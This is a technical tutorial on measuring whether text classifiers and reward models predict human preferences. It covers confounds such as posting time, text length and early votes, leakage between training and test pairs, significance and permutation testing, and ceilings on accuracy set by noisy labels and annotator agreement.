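Unequal exposure is a bigger problem. In the tomato thread, answer A has 41 upvotes and answer B has 12. If 1,000 visitors saw A and only 200 saw B, because B was posted later, then B was more popular among the people who saw it, with 6% upvoting it compared with 4.1% for A.

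Forums rarely publish view counts, so the Stanford dataset relies on posting times instead, with its rule that the later comment must have the higher score. (One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, but the explanation around it and the dataset's time field make the intention clear.)

One of the dataset's creators explains where the rule came from in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Any Discussion in the original paper*. The team first labelled the higher-scoring comment as the winner, regardless of when the comments were posted, and the language models they tried could not learn to predict these labels from the texts. In all the pairs that were easiest to learn, the later comment had won. Missing controls had inflated accuracy on Twitter, but here they hid a real pattern. Circumstances such as timing inflate accuracy when a classifier can infer them from the texts, and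 otherwise they mostly add noise to the labels.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to fiction in *LitBench*. Members of Reddit's r/WritingPrompts post short stories in response to a prompt, and others upvote them. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt, required at least 10 upvotes for each and a gap of at least 25% between them, and kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes. The longer story won 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so a classifier could have reached that accuracy by always picking the longer story. They then removed pairs until the longer story won half the time at every size of length difference. That left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

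Length is part of the text, and readers may actually prefer longer stories, but a model trained on pairs balanced for length can't learn that preference. Fein and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted a judge of writing quality that wouldn't reward padding.

The best models they trained agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs, and the best general-purpose AI model they tried, without training on the stories, agreed in 73%. They also trained a small model on looser versions of the training data and tested it on the same balanced pairs:

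| Training data | Number of pairs | Accuracy levelled off at |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about which story came later | 395,000 | about 65% |
| Later story wins, but no balancing of length | 1.03 million | about 70% |

The same small model did better than either when trained on the much smaller balanced set. The model trained without length balancing had learned to choose the longer story in most pairs, which doesn't help on a balanced test. Length balancing may not account for all of the improvement, because the larger dataset also lacked the 10-vote minimum, and the test pairs follow the same rules as the balanced training pairs, which favours the model trained on them.

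Fein and colleagues then tested whether their reward model could predict readers' preferences outside Reddit. They had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, picked the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and asked 46 people which of the two they preferred. The readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. They saw no vote counts and both stories were new, so posting time and authors' reputations can't explain the result. But the effect is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

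Under the later-wins rule, a classifier can still gain accuracy from signs that a text came late, and more data won't fix this. In Tan and colleagues' data, one of the words that counted most against a tweet was "icymi", short for "in case you missed it", which people write when they are repeating themselves. Tan and colleagues had balanced whether the winning tweet came first or second, but that isn't possible in LitBench or the Stanford dataset, where the rule makes the later text the winner. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for similar signs in a collection of 2.8 million texts, testing whether each feature that predicts people's choices is a stand-in for something outside the text, such as the time of day when the author posted it.

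### Pairs posted seconds apart

Pairing texts posted at nearly the same time equalises their exposure without determining which one wins. How close in time they must be depends on the site. In *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017) found that posts submitted to r/aww, a Reddit community for cute animals, scored about 64 on average at 6 a.m. and about 93 at 7 a.m., so even an hour's gap was too long. They paired captioned pictures within six communities, and in the two largest the paired posts were 15 seconds apart on average.

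They then tried to predict the winner from posting time alone. Choosing the earlier post was right 49 to 52% of the time, depending on the community, and a neural network given the exact posting times did no better. Any analyst can run the same check. If a model can beat chance using a circumstance such as posting time, without the text, the pairs haven't controlled for that circumstance.

The same check gave less reassuring results for authors, as features of their past activity predicted 55 to 68% of the winners. In a community for nail art, these features did slightly better than the caption and picture combined. Hessel and colleagues wanted to match authors as well, but at least 75% of submissions to r/pics came from people who had posted only once or had since deleted their accounts. The captions alone predicted 58 to 63% of the winners, but this accuracy isn't due only to wording, because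 the pictures differed and a caption usually describes its picture.

Comments in one discussion are harder to equalise. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) took sets of 10 consecutive comments from the same Reddit thread and tried to rank them by final score. Their classifier ordered two comments correctly 59.1% of the time on average. But timing evidently still mattered, even among neighbouring comments. Timing and position in the thread, without any text, were enough to pick out the top comment in 22 to 31% of the sets, compared with 15 to 19% for random guessing. Adding information about the text and the author improved on this in only four of the six communities.

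*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much data strict matching discards. The researchers started with 24 million Reddit posts that linked to YouTube videos and looked for two posts in the same community that shared one video under different titles. When the gap between the posts could be four hours or longer, the later post won only 44% of the time. Limiting the gap to 30 minutes reduced this bias but, after other filters, left just 1,883 pairs.

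To get more pairs, they relaxed the match to videos in the same category with similar view counts, which gave 36,501 pairs. They also added pairs in which the higher-scoring post linked to a video with no more views than the other post's video, reasoning that the title was probably responsible when a post succeeded with a less popular video. A fine-tuned language model reached 74% accuracy on pairs built in these ways.

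The last group of pairs, which supplies 67,359 of the 86,035 in the combined dataset, is a problem because Hu and colleagues selected them by which post won. In these pairs, the winning post never has the more-watched video, so a title that reveals a famous singer or a blockbuster game is a clue that the post lost. Some of the 74% accuracy could come from such clues, just as a model trained on pairs in which the later post won could benefit from signs of lateness.

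### Rankings and early votes

Two comments posted in the same second can have very different audiences. Reddit places comments with high scores nearer the top, where more people read them and vote on them. It also displays the scores, which may lead people to vote as others did. In an MIT News report, the economist Sinan Aral explains that ordinary voting records can't settle how much this matters, because a high score could reflect high quality or early positive ratings that led to more.

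Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated a comment's quality from its starting score with an experiment on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they manipulated ratings at random, so that comments of the same average quality started with different scores. A positive manipulation made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Negative manipulations had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that where a rating ends up depends on how it began. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts found a large effect from a single random vote.

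An average boost of 25% is close to the smallest gap that LitBench accepts between a winner and a loser. If r/WritingPrompts behaves like the site in the experiment, some of its winners may have won because of who happened to vote first. This luck is unrelated to the text, so it makes the labels noisier and lowers the accuracy. Early votes can also exaggerate a real difference, because later votes may turn a slight preference among the first few readers into a large margin.

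Algorithms that choose what to show cause a worse problem, because their decisions can depend on the text. Jung and An point out that in a recommender system's logs, an item's position and audience depend on the system's earlier estimate of its appeal. A classifier trained on the clicks may then learn what the recommender tends to promote. It could predict new clicks very well because the recommender is still promoting the same things, yet still reveal little about readers.

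Some sites avoid part of the problem by listing texts chronologically. Twitter did this when Tan and colleagues collected their data, and so did the Guardian's comment pages, which Risch and Krestel studied in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020). Earlier Guardian comments still got more upvotes because most readers never went past the first page. Risch and Krestel corrected for this by comparing each comment with those in the same position under other articles. For example, a third-placed comment that received 20% of the upvotes given to the first ten comments counted as a success if third-placed comments usually received a smaller share. With this correction, a neural network could distinguish the most successful tenth of comments from the least successful tenth with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% using length alone.

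### Keeping only clear winners

When one comment has two upvotes and another has one, the difference is weak evidence that readers preferred the first. If the analyst keeps such pairs, many labels will be nearly random, and even a good model will have low accuracy. Most researchers therefore set a minimum margin. Hessel and colleagues required the winner to have at least twice the loser's score and 20 points more, and Hu and colleagues used the same rule.

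The margin also affects how impressive the accuracy looks. Suppose that half of the gardening analyst's 2,000 held-out pairs are close contests and half are clear wins, and the classifier predicts 58% of the close contests and 82% of the clear wins correctly, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The analyst could report 82% by dropping the close contests, without improving the classifier. That figure would apply only to pairs in which one answer clearly beat the other, and someone choosing between two decent drafts is probably facing a close contest. Tan and colleagues' 65.6% likewise applies to the most lopsided tenth of the pairs that had passed their other filters. The Stanford documentation recommends reporting a curve that shows accuracy at each ratio of scores, so that readers can find the accuracy for the kind of pair they care about.

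A strict margin can also change which features predict the winner. When Risch and Krestel split 9 million Amazon book reviews into a more helpful and a less helpful half, the average lengths were nearly the same, at 1,076 and 1,055 characters. In the most and least helpful tenths, the averages were 677 and 1,387. A classifier that used only length, trained on the extreme tenths, was right about new extreme reviews 67% of the time. Trained on the two halves, it was right about new extreme reviews only 34% of the time, so what it had learned about length was mostly backwards for them. An analyst who looked only at the extremes would conclude that length matters a great deal to readers, which would be wrong for most reviews.

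The effect isn't always so large. Hessel and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with a minimum difference of 4 points instead of 20 and got similar results.

These drawbacks come from filtering the test pairs. Whether to filter the training pairs is a separate decision, and the evidence on it is mixed. On the Stanford dataset's cooking questions, a model trained only on pairs in which the winner had at least double the score, with a cap on pairs per thread, did better even on test pairs with fairly close scores. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that, for answers from the Stack Exchange forums, pairs with small score gaps trained preference models as well as pairs with large ones. Training on extremes clearly helped with the Amazon reviews but not with the Guardian comments. An analyst can safely try training with and without the filter, provided the test pairs stay the same.

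### Shuffling the order

After filtering, the analyst must shuffle the texts in each pair so that a classifier reading both together can't learn to predict the winner from its position. A Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores each text separately. AI models that are simply asked to choose between A and B also tend to favour one position whatever the texts say. Fein and colleagues corrected for this by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

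Shuffling is easy, but it only removes clues from the layout of the file. If a late story reads like one, a classifier can still recognize it from the text.

### Assigning readers at random

Matching can equalise only the circumstances that the analyst has thought of and can find in the records. For example, the forum's data may not show that a popular website linked to one of two answers for an hour. When a site instead randomly assigns each visitor to one of two versions, the two groups of visitors are alike on average in every respect, including ones that nobody recorded.

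A randomised test also solves a problem that matching cannot, which is that a pair may exist because of how the first text did. Tan and colleagues note that some authors probably tweeted a link again because they were disappointed by the response to their first tweet. Those first tweets would then be unusually weak or unlucky. Both tweets also went to the same followers, and someone who had already shared the link had little reason to share it again. In a randomised test, someone writes both versions before any reader has seen either, and each reader sees only one.

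Random assignment also wastes less data. Tan and colleagues had to discard more than 99% of their pairs, partly to avoid differences in timing and audience. A site that randomises can keep every pair it tests, including those with close results, and calculate how much of each difference could be due to chance.

A site can still spoil the experiment by showing visitors the running vote count, because a few chance early votes for one version could influence later voters. Clicks on headlines avoid this problem, since readers don't usually see how many others have clicked. The website Upworthy compared clicks on different headlines for the same article and picture, and assigned the headlines to readers at random, so Jung and An can attribute differences in clicks to wording alone.

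Only the owner of a site can usually run such a test, and most owners don't publish the results. Some datasets offer a compromise. KuaiRand, a collection of records from a video app, includes videos that the app inserted at random among the recommended ones in people's feeds. Jung and An drew their test pairs from these insertions, matching two videos of similar length that the same person saw on the same day. The viewing histories that their models used as inputs still came from the ordinary recommended feed, so some of the data the models learned from was not randomised.

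## Testing that the accuracy is above chance

A classifier that has learned nothing will still score above 50% on about half of all test sets, so the analyst has to rule out luck before interpreting an accuracy. This is easy when the held-out pairs are independent of one another and of the training pairs, but pairs often share texts, threads or authors.

### The classifier two-sample test

The procedure that Lopez-Paz and Oquab analyse takes two samples of any kind and has five steps:

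1. Label every item in one sample 0 and every item in the other 1.
2. Shuffle all the items together and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often an accuracy at least that high would occur if both samples came from the same distribution.

The assumption in the last step is the null hypothesis, and the resulting probability is the p-value. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

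Each item in preference data is a pair of texts in random order, with a label that records whether the first or the second text won. The null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the two texts, so for any pair, the first text is as likely to win as the second. Rejecting this hypothesis establishes claim 1.

Under the null hypothesis, predicting each held-out pair is like calling a coin toss. The accuracy on n pairs then varies around 50% with a standard error of

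√(0.25 / n)

For 400 pairs the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is two standard errors above chance. A classifier that had learned nothing would do that well about 1 time in 40. The gardening analyst's 70% on 2,000 pairs is almost 18 standard errors above chance.

The analyst also needs enough pairs to detect a real effect. The probability of detecting one is called the test's power. Rearranging Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the number of held-out pairs needed for 80% power:

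n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(0.25 − ε²)) / ε]²

Here ε is the amount by which the true accuracy exceeds 0.5, and 0.98 is half of 1.96, the usual cutoff for a two-sided test at 5%. Detecting a true accuracy of 55% requires about 780 pairs, and detecting one of 52% requires about 4,900. With 400 pairs, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would pass the test only about half the time. Moving pairs from training to testing increases the test's power but leaves the classifier less data to learn from, which may lower its accuracy.

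Even after a fair shuffle, the winner will rarely come first in exactly half of the pairs, so a classifier that always answers "first" may score slightly above 50%. The 2021 version of Ramdas and Wasserman's paper, written with Ilmun Kim and Aarti Singh, avoids this by calculating the error rate for each label separately and averaging the two. A classifier that always answers "first" is then right on all of the pairs where the winner comes first and none of the others, for an average of 50%. Showing the classifier every pair in both orders also works, but the analyst must still count 400 pairs as 400 observations, not 800.

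### Ten pairs from one thread

A thread with five answers yields ten pairs. If the classifier badly overrates one of the answers, it may get all four of that answer's pairs wrong, so the ten results are not ten independent pieces of evidence. For groups of equal size, the standard correction divides the number of pairs by

1 + (pairs per group − 1) × correlation within groups

where the correlation measures how much the results within a group tend to be right or wrong together. With ten pairs per group and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 pairs then carry as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.2 points, and an accuracy of 55% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. Detecting a true accuracy of 52% would take about 13,700 pairs instead of 4,900.

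Some correlation is unavoidable when pairs share texts. If the votes ranked the five answers at random, the average correlation among the results for the ten pairs would still be about 0.07. It is higher if the classifier does well in some threads and badly in others.

The simplest solution is to take one pair from each group. Jung and An did this with the Upworthy headlines, choosing the most clearly separated pair from each experiment. An analyst who wants to keep all the pairs can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups, such as threads, at random with replacement and recalculating the accuracy each time.

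### Leaks between training and test pairs

Sharing texts between training and held-out pairs is worse, because it can produce accuracy above chance from votes that have nothing to do with the texts. Suppose the votes rank answers A, B and C at random. A beat B in a training pair, and A is paired with C in the held-out set. A will beat C two times in three, because an answer that has beaten one rival probably has a lot of votes. A classifier that memorised A as a winner would therefore beat chance, and the analyst would wrongly accept claim 1.

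Something similar happened in biology, where researchers train neural networks to predict from the sequences of two proteins whether they interact. Published accuracies were typically 95 to 99%. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained six such methods. When they split the pairs at random, most proteins appeared in both training and test pairs. In two of the datasets, most proteins also appeared only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones, so remembering which kind of pair a protein had been in during training was nearly enough to predict whether its test pairs interacted.

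They then scrambled which proteins interacted in the training data, but kept the number of interactions each protein had. Accuracy fell only slightly, even though the data no longer made biological sense. Finally, they divided the proteins into two groups with dissimilar sequences. Accuracy fell to chance when they trained on pairs within one group and tested on pairs within the other.

Text pairs can leak in several ways, and each kind of split prevents a different one:

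| Split by | What stays on one side | What the classifier could otherwise exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | All pairs that share a text or a near copy of it | How that text did in another pair |
| Author | Everything by one person | Habits that identify a popular author |
| Topic | All texts about one question or event | Which answer or angle won last time |
| Time | Everything after a certain date | News and fashions that a forecaster couldn't have known about |

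In *Social Media Success Prediction*, Dubach trained models to predict from the title of a post on the news site Hacker News whether it would reach 100 points. When the posts were split randomly into training and test data, a combination of two models had an AUROC of 0.714. When Dubach trained the combination on posts from 2022 to early 2024 and tested it on posts from late 2024 onwards, the AUROC fell to 0.693. One of the two models had been matching test titles to near-duplicates in the training data, and it contributed almost nothing in the new test. Some of the drop may instead be due to changes in readers' tastes between the two periods.

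Larger drops occur when the same people and events appear throughout the dataset. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of splitting data for models that forecast how far posts, papers and products will spread. Random splitting inflated one model's score by up to 151% compared with a split by time. It also changed which model scored highest, although the highest-scoring model under the split by time was the researchers' own.

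An analyst can check for leaks between the training and test data by splitting the data in several ways and comparing the results. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) does this for a model that predicts how soon programmers will remove lines of code. The model's concordance, the share of comparable pairs it puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file. It was about 0.75 when they kept all the lines that a programmer had added in one step on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when they tested on a later period. Lines added together tend to last for similar lengths of time, and the split by file had put such lines in both the training and test data.

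Testing claim 1 doesn't require every split in the table. The analyst has to put pairs on the same side of the split whenever their labels could be related even if the texts had no influence. On the forum, that means putting each thread entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A classifier that recognises popular authors in both sets doesn't undermine claim 1, but its accuracy would overestimate how well it predicts choices involving newcomers' answers. The split has to match "the prediction task that the model is intended to support" (*bioLeak*, 2026).

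A random split can be justified when the aim is not to forecast. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) reports using one deliberately, because the aim was to learn whether a post's fit with current public interest identifies viral posts. For rumour detection, however, *It's about Time* (2023) found that most rumours on a topic appear within a very short time, so random splits put the same rumours in both the training and test sets, while a detector in real use has to deal with new ones. The models' errors under both kinds of split were mostly on new topics.

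None of these splits helps if a language model's pretraining data included the held-out texts and their results, so the analyst also needs to check for memorisation.

### Shuffling the votes

In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the votes to break any link between them and the texts, measures the accuracy again, and repeats this many times. If the real accuracy is higher than all 999 accuracies measured on shuffled votes, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test does not assume that pairs are independent coin tosses.

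The analyst should shuffle the five vote counts among the five answers in each thread, then work out the winners of the ten pairs again. Flipping a separate coin for each pair would treat the pairs as independent and understate how much the accuracy varies by luck. It could also produce impossible results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The test has two versions. In one, the analyst trains the classifier once and shuffles only the votes in the test set. In the other, the analyst shuffles all the votes and trains a new classifier each time. In the 2016 version of their paper, Ramdas and Wasserman preferred retraining. They argued that shuffling only the test set tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether any classifier can learn to. The 2021 version proves that both methods keep the rate of false alarms below the chosen limit. An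 analyst whose classifier is a large language model can therefore shuffle only the test votes and avoid training the model 999 times, which would be very expensive.

However, retraining can also show how much accuracy comes from the rule for selecting pairs. The Stanford dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment has more votes, so signs that a comment was written later predict the winner. An analyst could shuffle the votes within each thread, select pairs by the same rule, and retrain the classifier. If it still scored 54% on average, the real accuracy would have to beat 54%, because the rule alone produces that much.

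### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose an analyst tries 20 classifiers on the same 400 held-out pairs and reports the best accuracy. If none of them has learned anything and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 55% accuracy is about 40%. Classifiers trained on the same data make similar mistakes, which reduces that chance but doesn't eliminate it.

The analyst can avoid the problem by choosing among models with a separate part of the training data and using the held-out pairs only once, as Tan and colleagues did with their second set of tweets. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the test does not restrict model selection within the training data. If someone has already compared the models on the held-out pairs, a permutation test can account for this by also picking the best of the 20 models after every shuffle. The same precautions apply to choosing prompts,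 features or the minimum margin between winner and loser.

### Whether accuracy is a wasteful test

Some statisticians think accuracy is a poor way to detect differences. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) compared two tests for finding brain regions that respond differently to vocal and non-vocal sounds, using scans of about 200 people who had each listened to 20 sounds of each kind. A test that compared average activity found 1,232 regions. A test based on a classifier's accuracy found 441, and the first test had also found 399 of those.

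They give several reasons for the difference. Accuracy counts only whether each prediction is right, so it discards information about how clearly the classifier separated the cases. With 40 trials, accuracy can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Holding out data for testing also leaves less for training. In their simulations, which mostly involved differences in averages, tests designed for such differences usually did better than tests of accuracy.

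In 2016, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman showed that the accuracy of a standard linear classifier is rate-optimal for telling apart two normal distributions that differ only in their averages. This means that as the number of measured features grows, the accuracy test's required sample size grows no faster than that of the best possible test. The accuracy test may still need several times as much data. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated from these results that it needs at least 6.3 times as much as a classical test of averages. The 2021 version of the 2016 paper gives a relative efficiency of 0.564, which corresponds to about 1.8 times as much. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) shows that accuracy tests with suitably chosen classifiers are also near-optimal for several broader families of distributions.

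The two sides agree more than this suggests. The 2021 paper recommends a specially designed test when data are scarce and the analyst can say what difference to look for, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to specify. Preference data usually suit a flexible classifier, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a preferred answer might differ from a rejected one. With 2,000 held-out pairs, accuracy changes in steps of 0.05 percentage points, which are small enough to hardly matter. But an analyst who only suspects that people prefer longer answers should count how often they choose them, which requires no classifier or training data.

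Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, avoid some of the waste by replacing accuracy with a statistic based on how the classifier's scores rank the items, and by using each part of the data in turn for training and for testing. Because the same data are used for both, Chen and Lei need extra assumptions to show that the p-values are valid.

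### Why a result at chance proves less

A valid result above chance shows that the texts differ in some way, but the difference can be tiny. With a million independent held-out pairs, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so an accuracy of 50.2% is four standard errors above chance. An editor who used that classifier to choose between headlines would pick the winner only about two more times per thousand choices than by tossing a coin.

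The classifier may also be detecting a difference that nobody cares about. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether classifiers could distinguish real photographs from computer-generated ones, the accuracy was nearly perfect however good the images looked. The generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns, which were enough to identify them.

Accuracy does set a lower limit on how much the two groups of pairs differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) states the relation for the best possible classifier, when the two groups are the same size:

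2 × accuracy = 1 + total variation distance

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70%, the distance is at least 0.4. It could be larger, because a better classifier might exist.

For the same reason, a result at chance shows only that this model, with this much data, did not find a difference, as happened with the first labels for the Stanford dataset. The test set may also have been too small. An accuracy of 50.5% on 400 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45.6% to 55.4%, so the true accuracy could easily be 54%. An analyst who suspects there is nothing to find can check the method by planting a weak pattern in a copy of the data, for example by relabelling the pairs so that the longer text wins 55% of the time. If the classifier misses that pattern too, its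 failure on the real votes is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

Passing the test establishes only claim 1. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would make the p-value smaller, but it wouldn't help distinguish persuasive wording from an author's recognisable habits or signs that a comment came late.

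## How high the accuracy could go

An accuracy of 65% can be close to the highest possible on one set of pairs and poor on another. Suppose that in every pair, two thirds of readers prefer one answer and a third prefer the other. No classifier could then predict a randomly chosen reader's choice more than 67% of the time. *IsoVRBench* (2026), by contrast, tests reward models on pairs of videos that differ by a deliberate change, such as reused frames. People chose the right video in 84 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the change, so a model with 65% accuracy would get many pairs wrong that people get right.

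The *ceiling* is the highest pair accuracy that any model could reach, given the randomness in people's choices and in the labels.

### The best possible guess

Suppose someone knows the probability p that the first text in a pair will win. The best guess is the text that is more likely to win, and this guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Averaging over all the pairs gives

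ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the equivalent formula for errors. The lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p.

For the three chess players with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the highest possible accuracy is the 71% from the earlier example, which is the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5.

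An analyst can judge an accuracy of 65% by dividing its improvement over chance, which is 50%, by the largest possible improvement. If the highest possible accuracy is 67%, the model has gained 15 of the 17 available points, or about 90%. If the highest possible accuracy is 95%, it has gained 15 of 45, or a third.

The ceiling depends on how different the texts are. Sun and colleagues calculate how often a reader who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the better of two responses whose scores are normally distributed. This rate, which is also the ceiling for predicting that reader's choices, is 67.5% when the standard deviation of the scores is 1, 77.8% when it is 2, and 84.3% when it is about 3.2. Dropping pairs with similar scores from the test set therefore raises the ceiling as well as the accuracy.

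The highest possible accuracy also depends on the model's input. If two thirds of readers always choose answer A and the rest always choose B, a model given only the texts can reach at most 67%, but one also given the reader's identity can reach 100%.

### Why choices are partly random

One source of randomness is that people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared AI responses written with and without access to personal information about them. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by 10 points.

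People also disagree with one another. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that researchers should measure both how often people repeat their own choices and how often they agree with each other, because comparing the two helps show why labels vary. If people repeat their own choices 95% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, they have different tastes, and a model could predict more accurately by learning each person's preferences. If both figures are 70%, knowing who is choosing probably won't help much.

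The third source is too few votes or clicks. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 1.2% and 1.0%, and a site shows each one to 3,000 readers. On average the better headline gets 36 clicks and the other gets 30, but luck can reverse the order. The true difference is 0.2 percentage points, and the observed difference varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The better headline therefore gets more clicks about 77% of the time. The site would need to show each headline to about 14,700 readers to raise this to 95%.

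Asking more readers about each pair can remove this last kind of randomness, even if individual readers remain unpredictable. If 55% of readers prefer answer A, the ceiling for predicting one reader's choice is 55%. But A will win a vote among 1,001 readers 99.9% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting the majority's choice is 99.9%. An analyst who reports a ceiling should therefore specify whether the model is predicting individual choices or majorities.

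### When the label names the wrong winner

Labels based on a few clicks often name the wrong winner, which makes a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time, the model picks the true winner 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model's choice matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). Its measured accuracy is therefore 74%, and even a perfect model would score only 80%.

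An analyst who knows how accurate the labels are can work backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + label accuracy − 1) / (2 × label accuracy − 1)

Here that gives 0.54 / 0.60 = 90%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the model and the labels are both more likely to be wrong when the choice between two texts is close. Suppose that both are always right on one half of the pairs, while on the other half the labels are right 60% of the time and the model 80% of the time. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%, but the measured accuracy is now 78%. The formula would then put the model's true accuracy at 97% instead of 90%.

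Some labelling errors don't limit the measured accuracy. If comments get fewer votes because they were posted late, and their text shows that they were late, the model can learn the labels' mistakes and score above 80% while being worse at finding the comment that readers would prefer under equal conditions.

### Why annotators' agreement is not the limit

Developers often compare a reward model's accuracy with how often two annotators agree. In an influential early example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the annotators who supplied the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%.

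A model can predict people's choices more accurately than two annotators agree with each other, so a model at 72.4% may not be close to the limit. Two annotators can disagree because either of them makes an unusual choice, whereas a model can consistently pick the more popular response. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

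The same arithmetic gives a range for the ceiling. If people choose independently and two of them agree with probability a, then the ceiling for predicting one person's choice lies between

a and ½ + √((a − ½) / 2)

The ceiling is at the top of the range if every pair is equally hard, and at the bottom only if choices on every pair are either unanimous or evenly split. For annotators who agree 72.6% of the time, the range is 72.6% to 84%, so the reward model may still have had plenty of room to improve. For someone who makes the same choice 68% of the time when shown a pair again, the range is 68% to 80%.

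*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses a better comparison. Its upper bound for predicting individual votes is how often the majority's choice matches one person's vote.

Accuracy can go even higher when the classifier predicts majority choices, because voting cancels out some of the individual variation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77% when the majority choice of three annotators replaced a single annotator's choice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models generally agree more with the majority of three people than with individual people.

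*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this difference. At least three experts compared the two AI-written research reports in each of 5,651 pairs, and each label was the majority's choice. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the best model matched 65.7% of the majority labels in the test set. The paper calls 71.4% a "practical upper bound" and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

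If the experts voted independently, 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be. If all the pairs were equally hard, about 83% of experts would favour the more popular report in each pair, and a majority of three would favour it 92% of the time. But the pairs probably varied in difficulty, since the experts agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The ceiling is therefore between 71.4% and 92%, and the model may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

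In practice, a model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, but a language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Tan and colleagues' classifier did better on pairs of tweets than the average person who tried the task.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In one simulation, two annotators followed the same rule but made random errors. Their agreement with each other was 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. Because the two annotators followed the same rule, the result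 also applies to one person who labels everything twice. In further simulations, the model could still exceed the annotators' agreement when they had different standards, but not if it lacked too much of the information they used.

### Estimating the ceiling from votes

With several votes on each pair, an analyst can estimate the ceiling more directly by treating each text's share of the votes as its probability of winning and averaging the larger share over all pairs. This estimate is too high when each pair has few votes. With one vote per pair, for example, the larger share is always 100%, however random the choices are.

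This problem affects the ceilings that Zhu and colleagues report for their graphic designs. Five designers judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of them sided with the majority. Zhu and colleagues use that figure as a ceiling for their model, which reached 61.1%. But each designer's vote helped decide the majority. If five people each toss a coin, on average 68.75% of them will match the majority, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time.

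Their second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model would get every 4–1 and 5–0 vote right and half of the 3–2 votes. This method, too, would give a ceiling of 68.75% if the designers had voted by tossing coins. The vote counts imply that two designers agreed about 57.6% of the time, so a model could correctly predict one designer's choice at most about 69.5% of the time.

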